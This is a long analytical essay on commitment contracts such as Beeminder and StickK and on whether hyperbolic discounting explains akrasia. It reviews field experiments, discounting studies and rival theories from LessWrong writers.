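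*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, by Giné, Karlan and Zinman, reports a trial in the Philippines of a contract without a reward. The researchers offered smokers an account in which they deposited their own money for six months and forfeited it to charity if they then failed a urine test. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of StickK. Giné and colleagues found that 11% of those offered the account took it up, and that the offer raised the proportion who passed the test by 3 percentage points. By the same rough calculation, the contract raised the chance of passing by about 27 points among those who took it up.

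Both trials contradict the idea that only willpower separates people who sign contracts from people who don't. They give less support to Reeves's view that only binding works, since plain rewards produced the most quitters in the American trial. Beeminder accepts this in its post, but points out that someone without a sponsor to fund rewards can always find somebody to collect penalties.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, question whether people sign contracts for the reason that Strotz and Reeves suppose. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Anyone confident of their self-control has no reason to choose the conditional payment. Yet 64% chose it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16. The contracts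 also increased attendance, by an average of 3.5 visits among participants randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition.

But the researchers also offered people $80 if they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% chose these contracts. Those who took a contract to go more were also more likely to take one to go less, which is hard to explain as self-control. The researchers think many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Two other findings support this. People who were more aware of their own inconsistency were no more likely to sign, and telling participants that members tend to overestimate their future visits made them less likely to choose a contract to go more.

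Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts to attend more left the people who took them worse off by the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others went too rarely at the start of the four weeks and crammed in visits at the end.

Reeves predicted that a distant deadline would lead to this cramming, and Beeminder's daily line should reduce it. The researchers similarly found that paying people a fixed amount per visit would be more efficient than their contracts. But a daily line doesn't stop people from misjudging what they can do, and it gives them more chances to lose money. Whether Beeminder's users benefit overall depends partly on whether the one-week delay lets them correct a bad target before it has cost them much. Neither the gym experiment nor the smoking trials tested a contract that users could revise.

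### Objections and Reeves's replies

Some people doubt that there is anything to fix, because they think actions reveal what people want. On this view, people who never exercise don't want to, and Beeminder forces them to do something they only think they want to do. Beeminder replies that people have kept using the service since 2008, so by the same reasoning they must want to bind themselves. The gym experiment weakens this reply, since it shows that people also sign contracts for other reasons, including by mistake. Persistent use is better evidence than a single decision to sign, because long-standing users have experienced the downsides and could have quit with a week's notice.

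*The Want-Can-Will Test for Akrasia* (2011) proposes three questions about a goal to separate akrasia from self-delusion: how certain are you that you want to do it, that you can, and that you will? Someone who is sure of the first two but doubts the third because of their record is akratic and should use a contract.

The test is useful for ruling out people who doubt their ability, since a penalty would only punish them. Its weak point is the first question. One user on Beeminder's forum observed that their certainty about wanting something could fade. Muehlhauser would probably have said he wanted to learn German until he reconsidered and dropped it. A contract might have kept him studying pointlessly, though with Beeminder he could have ended it a week after changing his mind.

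Another objection is that penalties add stress. One LessWrong member told Reeves that whenever his system for organizing tasks broke down, he got nothing done for weeks, and that a threat of punishment would make him more miserable. Reeves answered that in that case he wasn't genuinely akratic. If anyone whom contracts don't suit is judged not to have been akratic, the theory comes close to being unfalsifiable. Reeves also gave a better answer. He said that a small daily effort to keep the system in order might prevent those weeks of misery, so the stress of a contract would be like an insurance premium.

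In 2025, Reeves asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool for a report on whether contracts like Beeminder's work, and he published it with his comments. He did not check most of the studies it described. He agreed that contracts can cause stress and that people who choose them may be more motivated than others. But he rejected the report's claim that contracts work by exploiting loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. This fits his original argument, in which the important thing about a penalty is that it comes soon.

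The report also said that dieters tended to regain weight once their contracts ended. Reeves replied that obviously one can't let the contract end. He borrowed a comparison from Katy Milkman, who co-wrote the grocery study, between commitment devices and insulin, which people with diabetes have to keep taking. The discounting model also predicts relapse. A fine changes what the late-night reader gains by reading but doesn't change her discount curve, so without the fine she will read again. But relapse isn't inevitable. In the Philippine trial, the effect persisted in a surprise test of smokers at 12 months, six months after the contract had ended. Reeves notes that many Beeminder users say they have formed habits and no longer need the service.

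A difficulty with his argument is that a later self clever enough to see through lists and routines can also avoid paying by entering 60 minutes of imaginary study. Reeves singled out as important the AI-written report's finding that StickK users whose results nobody verified claimed to have lost more weight than users whose results were verified. When users report their own results, a contract binds only people who won't lie to keep their money, so it still relies on a rule they have to enforce themselves.

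## Do people discount hyperbolically, and would that explain akrasia?

Crowley told LessWrong's readers that hyperbolic discounting was very well confirmed, and the case for Beeminder depends heavily on it. In December 2011 Gwern, a frequent contributor to the site, asked in *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?* whether it happens at all outside the laboratory, arguing that if people's preferences flipped as rewards came near, businesses should be making far more money from it than they do.

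The worry is what economists call a money pump. Ten days ahead, the late-night reader values rest at 8.3 and reading at 5.5, so she would pay nearly 3 to swap a late night for an early one. At bedtime she would pay up to 10 to swap back. She would end up with her original late night and less money, and a trader could repeat this every night. Gwern saw little of this kind of exploitation. To him, the dieting and gambling industries seemed fairly small, and Beeminder seemed useful but not a breakthrough.

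Commenters replied that plenty of businesses profit from impatience, such as those offering payday loans, credit cards and refund anticipation loans, in which a tax preparer gives a customer a smaller sum now in exchange for their later tax refund. But as one commenter conceded, these loans show only that some people discount steeply. The lender profits from the customer's impatience even if the customer never changes their mind. Another commenter pointed out that a lender who charges too much will lose customers to a cheaper one. Subscriptions with a cheap introductory period come closer to a real money pump, since people sign up intending to reconsider and then put it off.

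The scarcity of money pumps is weak evidence for or against hyperbolic discounting, because a pump works only if a trader is there on both occasions and the customer doesn't notice the pattern.

### The Danish experiment

Gwern's main evidence was an experiment by Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011), in *Discounting Behavior*. They asked a representative sample of 413 Danish adults to choose between a sum of money and a larger sum that came between two weeks and a year later. The earlier payment was sometimes immediate and sometimes 30 days away. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their choices.

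The researchers also measured attitudes to risk, to estimate how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get more of it. Someone who turns down a larger, later sum may be impatient, or may not care much about the extra. Correcting for this lowered the average discount rate from 18.3% a year to 5.6%. Even at the higher rate, the $200 cheque that Ainslie offers his audiences, payable in three years, would be worth about $121 today, so the average Dane would wait for it.

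Andersen and colleagues found no sign of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A test of whether beta differs from 1 gave a p-value of 0.55. When they fitted a simple hyperbola, the annual rate was 5.7% for a delay of one day and 5.5% for a delay of one year, so the curve was almost exponential. They had expected much more hyperbolic behavior and were surprised.

The experiment is weaker evidence about very short delays, since nobody had to wait less than two weeks for the larger sum. When the researchers used only the two shortest delays, one of their models gave a discount rate of 12.6% for one day and 5.2% for a month. But the 12.6% figure had a standard error of 10.5 percentage points, so the apparent decline could easily be noise.

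Gwern suggested that hyperbolic discounting might be a failing of the young, because most of the earlier evidence came from university students. Andersen and colleagues' results give this idea little support, though their paper's introduction makes it seem plausible. They repeated their experiment with students in Copenhagen and again found neither quasi-hyperbolic nor simple hyperbolic discounting. Under a more flexible curve, the students' discount rates fell from 19% for a week to 4.4% for a year, but the test for any departure from exponential discounting gave a p-value of 0.18.

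Two of the same researchers, Harrison and Lau, had already suggested why earlier experiments found so much more hyperbolic discounting. In a 2005 reply to Ainslie, *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?*, they argued that participants may doubt that an experimenter will pay them later. Cash today avoids that doubt, so people take it and look impatient. If both payments are in the future, the doubt applies to both. In one experiment they cite, offering the earlier payment immediately raised discount rates by 28 percentage points. However, they accept that delaying both payments also makes quasi-hyperbolic discounting impossible to detect, because it removes the comparison with the present. The Danish experiment is stronger on this point because it tested both immediate and delayed earlier payments and found no significant difference between them.

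### Asking the same people again

The Danes made all their choices in one session. A preference reversal happens as time passes, so the direct test is to ask people in advance and again when the reward is close. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) reports two such tests.

In their first experiment, 128 people chose between payments of just over £20, with £1 more for waiting an extra week. They chose again every Tuesday as the dates approached. In the second, 201 Americans chose between a $20 Amazon gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, and anyone who wanted the $20 got it within an hour, because the researchers slept in shifts so that someone could always send it.

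Hyperbolic discounters who change their minds should mostly switch to the sooner reward. The table shows how many switches went each way in these experiments and in three earlier ones that Read and colleagues used for comparison.

| Participants and choice | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 128 people, payments a week apart | 44 | 42 |
| 201 Americans, gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
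| Patients in an addiction program, money | 26 | 4 |
| MBA students, money | 29 | 66 |
| Junk food or fruit | 70 | 5 |

The addiction patients may have known that their first choice wasn't binding, and so given it little thought. Both they and the MBA students could also discuss the choice with each other, which might explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

The food study, the only one of the five to offer something to eat, has by far the most lopsided result. Most people planned to have fruit in a week's time, then took chocolate or nuts when the time came. Read, who had also worked on that study, doubts that the passage of time was the cause. Read and colleagues prefer the economist George Loewenstein's explanation that sights and smells arouse a desire. A tempting thing is usually visible when it is available, so people can easily mistake the effect of seeing it for an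 effect of its nearness. Someone who smells bacon while writing a shopping list will put bacon on the list even though they won't eat it for days, which hyperbolic discounting doesn't predict.

People also learn things as time passes. One participant in the second experiment switched to the immediate certificate after realizing that her husband's birthday was coming up.

These experiments count against the idea that people discount all rewards hyperbolically. They are less informative about temptation, because a person who takes a gift certificate today hasn't enjoyed anything yet and may not spend it for a month.

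In the LessWrong post *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2012) suggested that people learn to be consistent as they mature because inconsistency is painful. In the comments, he admitted that Gwern's evidence pointed to little or no inconsistent discounting, but the phenomenon seemed so real to him that he suspected a flaw in the study. Read and colleagues agree that people constantly break their resolutions but dispute the cause.

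### Mistakes that look like hyperbolas

A more recent experiment calls the curve itself into question. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) suspected that people find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them, so they make a rough guess that takes too little account of the length of the delay. Such guesses would make people too impatient over short delays and too patient over long ones, which is the pattern a hyperbola describes.

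To test this, Enke and colleagues removed the delay. Participants valued sums that they would receive immediately, but which the experimenters had "shrunk" by 4% a given number of times. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times is worth about $30.60. The correct values follow an exponential curve, but participants undervalued sums shrunk once or twice and overvalued those shrunk many times, much as they did with real delays. People who made larger errors here also tended to look more hyperbolic when choosing between payments at different times, with a correlation of 0.34. The researchers attribute about 85% of the decline in impatience over longer delays to mistakes of this kind.

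But people became more patient when the experimenters pushed both payments into the future, and this effect was unrelated to how difficult they found the task. It also disappeared when there was no real delay. So the long curve of the hyperbola seems to be mostly an artifact, while something like beta, an extra penalty on whatever isn't immediate, seems to be real.

That penalty is small for money and larger for other things. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had people decide in advance how to spread tedious work over time and then decide again later. They found very little inconsistency over money but considerably more over work. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated beta at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. The estimate for effort fell between those for money and for rewards that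 people consume.

The size of the gap between money and other rewards is uncertain. In an earlier review of 220 estimates, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) also found that people are present-biased on average, but the gap became weaker after they corrected for selective reporting. Money can tempt people too if it arrives quickly enough. In an experiment in Kenya described in *How Soon is Now?*, 494 people who could receive payments on their phones at once showed strong present bias.

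With a beta of 0.75, the late-night reader would still go to bed as planned. At a daily factor of 0.9, she would value rest at 67.5 at bedtime and reading at 60. She would break her plan only if reading were worth between 67.5 and 90 to her, since above 90 she wouldn't have planned an early night. With the beta for money, the range shrinks to between 84 and 90. Present bias of average strength therefore explains why people give in when the decision was fairly close to begin with. It doesn't explain why someone would repeatedly sacrifice a large benefit for a small pleasure, unless that person's beta is well below average.

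### Why evolution might have left the flaw in

The blogger taw raised a different objection in *Akrasia Theory and Beeminder update* (2013). If hyperbolic discounting is a mistake, an animal that discounted even slightly more consistently should have outcompeted the others. Crowley had guessed that hyperbolic discounting is easier for a brain to implement, but taw pointed out that exponential discounting is mathematically very simple. The error might also do little harm outside the laboratory because other habits compensate for it. taw could find no convincing argument against this but preferred the more radical answer that hyperbolic discounting fits the world better.

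Reeves replied in the comments that he had always thought of hyperbolic discounting as something that worked in the ancestral environment, like eating as much fat and sugar as possible. He pointed taw to Ainslie's pigeon experiment. taw read the paper, thought it absurd that a bird would accept a third of the food to get it three seconds sooner, and suspected an artifact of the experiment. That is a fair complaint about how steeply the pigeons discounted, but it doesn't explain the more interesting result, that some of them pecked a key to remove the temptation in advance.

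taw had no proof that hyperbolic discounting fits the world, but Peter Sozou had published a model in 1998 that supplies a reason. Suppose that a reward may disappear before one can collect it, and that the risk of this is r per day. The chance that it is still there after D days is e^(−rD), so someone who knows r should discount exponentially. Now suppose that r is unknown, and that low values are more likely than high ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging over all the possible values of r gives

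∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−r/k) e^(−rD) dr = 1 / (1 + kD)

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. It arises because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably safe, so each further day of waiting adds less risk than the day before. Likewise, in taw's example, a mixture of radioactive elements decays more and more slowly because the fast-decaying ones disappear first.

The model justifies the curve, but Read and colleagues point out that it doesn't justify changing one's mind. Suppose the late-night reader discounts only because of this risk, with k = 1 per day. If ten days pass and both rewards are still available, she has learned that the risk is probably low, and her k should fall to 1/11. At bedtime she will value rest at about 92 and reading at 60, so she will go to bed.

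Her preference reverses only if she uses the original k every time, as if she had learned nothing. Evolution might well have produced a fixed rule like that if updating the estimate took a lot of effort and animals rarely had to stick to plans made days before. But this explanation again assumes that the error did little harm, an assumption that Sozou's model seemed to make unnecessary.

### Rival explanations

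Even if people discount hyperbolically, a preference that reverses over time isn't akrasia in the strict sense. Most rival accounts on LessWrong concern a conflict at the moment of action instead. LessWrong's summary of the topic contrasts people who want more willpower with people who want to resolve the conflict so that they feel like doing the task.

Scott Alexander, whose month-long oath had relied on Ainslie, proposed a theory without discounting in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (2021). He thinks three processes compete to control what a person does. The first favors staying still, the second favors whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and the third is conscious reasoning about what would be best. Each provides evidence for an action to the basal ganglia, the part of the brain that selects actions, and they select the action with the strongest evidence. Stephan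 Guyenet, whom Alexander quotes on lamprey brains, describes the process as an auction in which brain regions bid with dopamine, but Alexander thinks that at the deepest level the brain weighs evidence rather than holding an auction.

His main evidence comes from the effects of drugs. Stimulants increase dopamine in the frontal cortex, where he places most conscious reasoning, and they help people study. Antipsychotics reduce dopamine, and patients on very high doses would sit motionless and not get up even to eat. He also invites readers to wiggle a finger for one second and then to roll on the floor for one second. He expects them to do the first but not the second, though both take the same amount of time.

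This theory allows for strict akrasia, since a student can conclude that homework is best and still do something else. It also covers cases in which delay is irrelevant, such as Alexander's reluctance to spend five seconds putting away dishes. But it is hard to test, because we usually judge which process had the strongest case by what the person did. Alexander says that alcoholics often quit only when the evidence against drinking becomes overwhelming. If one doesn't quit, Alexander can say that the evidence wasn't overwhelming enough. The drug evidence avoids this circularity, but it is also compatible with discounting, since a drug that made distant rewards count for more would help people study too.

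P.J. Eby, who posts as pjeby, had offered a related account in *Improving The Akrasia Hypothesis* (2010). In his view, a person who can't get started has activated several conflicting "motor programs", or instructions for voluntary action, at once. Effective methods either quiet the competing programs or make the conflict easier to manage. Because people have different conflicts, no method can work for everyone. This fits the varied results readers reported with Alexander's oath. One commenter objected that if every failure to start counts as a conflict, the hypothesis predicts nothing.

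Others on LessWrong think akrasia is often confusion about what one wants. Someone who says they want to play the bouzouki, but soon puts it down whenever they pick it up, may want to have practiced without wanting to practice. Once they admit this, they can look for a way to make practice less unpleasant or give it up. Muehlhauser's German lessons are an example. *There is No Akrasia* goes further and recommends replacing the word with more specific descriptions of each problem.

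Anna Salamon published a newer account in November 2024, *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*. She treats willpower as credit that a person's conscious planner earns from the rest of the mind. The planner spends credit by making the person go on disappointing first dates, and earns it back with interest if one of them leads to a good relationship. Salamon explains burnout as the credit running out when the planner's plans keep failing to deliver anything the rest of the mind values. She calls this a toy model and offers only anecdotes for it. She later wrote that she still often used roughly this model, but felt the write-up was incorrect somehow or left something out.

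Salamon and Ainslie both think willpower depends on a person's track record. Ainslie thinks keeping a resolution makes the next one more credible, while Salamon thinks the effect depends on whether keeping it turned out to be worthwhile. If someone studied every day for a year and got nothing out of it, Ainslie would mostly expect her resolutions to be stronger by the end, and Salamon would expect her to be close to burnout.

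### Whether every theory recommends commitment devices

Reeves answered Alexander on Beeminder's blog in 2021. He wrote that if people give too much weight to immediate consequences, a commitment device helps by bringing the long-term consequences closer, and if Alexander is right, it helps by strengthening the case for what the person consciously thinks best. Reeves admitted that this was "suspiciously convenient" coming from him, but maintained that every theory he could think of involves giving too much weight to immediate consequences, so they all lead to the same advice. He compared discounting to Newton's physics, which is good enough at human scale even if a deeper theory is more accurate.

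The argument works fairly well for Alexander's theory. Alexander doubts that naive attempts to supply more evidence will succeed, because the brain is hard to fool, but a contract with real money at stake isn't a trick. One of his own examples is a teacher who threatens to fail a student unless the homework is done by tomorrow. The advice still isn't identical, because his theory gives a direct reason to expect stimulants to help.

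It works less well for the others:

- If Eby is right, a penalty helps only when it quiets the competing impulse, and whether it does will vary from person to person.
- If someone is confused about what they want, a contract may hold them to a goal they would be better off dropping.
- If Salamon is right, a contract that forces someone through unrewarding work uses up credit faster.

The clearest conflict is with the commenter on Crowley's post who worked with procrastinating students. If students avoid a paper because they associate it with pressure, a fine adds to that pressure. The fine might still get them to start, and a small daily target might keep the pressure from building up. But the explanation gives no reason to prefer a fine to something that makes the work feel less threatening.

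Reeves could reply, as he did to the LessWrong member whose task system kept breaking down, that some of these people aren't genuinely akratic. But then his argument depends heavily on his definition of akrasia. Once we assume that the person's plan is right and that only the pull of the moment stands in the way, it is hardly surprising that every theory supports using something to counter that pull.

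If Reeves is right that every theory predicts that commitment devices work, he also can't use their success as evidence for hyperbolic discounting in particular. People can use the devices without believing the theory. The post in which taw attacked it also reported progress on six Beeminder goals, which were on average 34 days away from costing taw any money.
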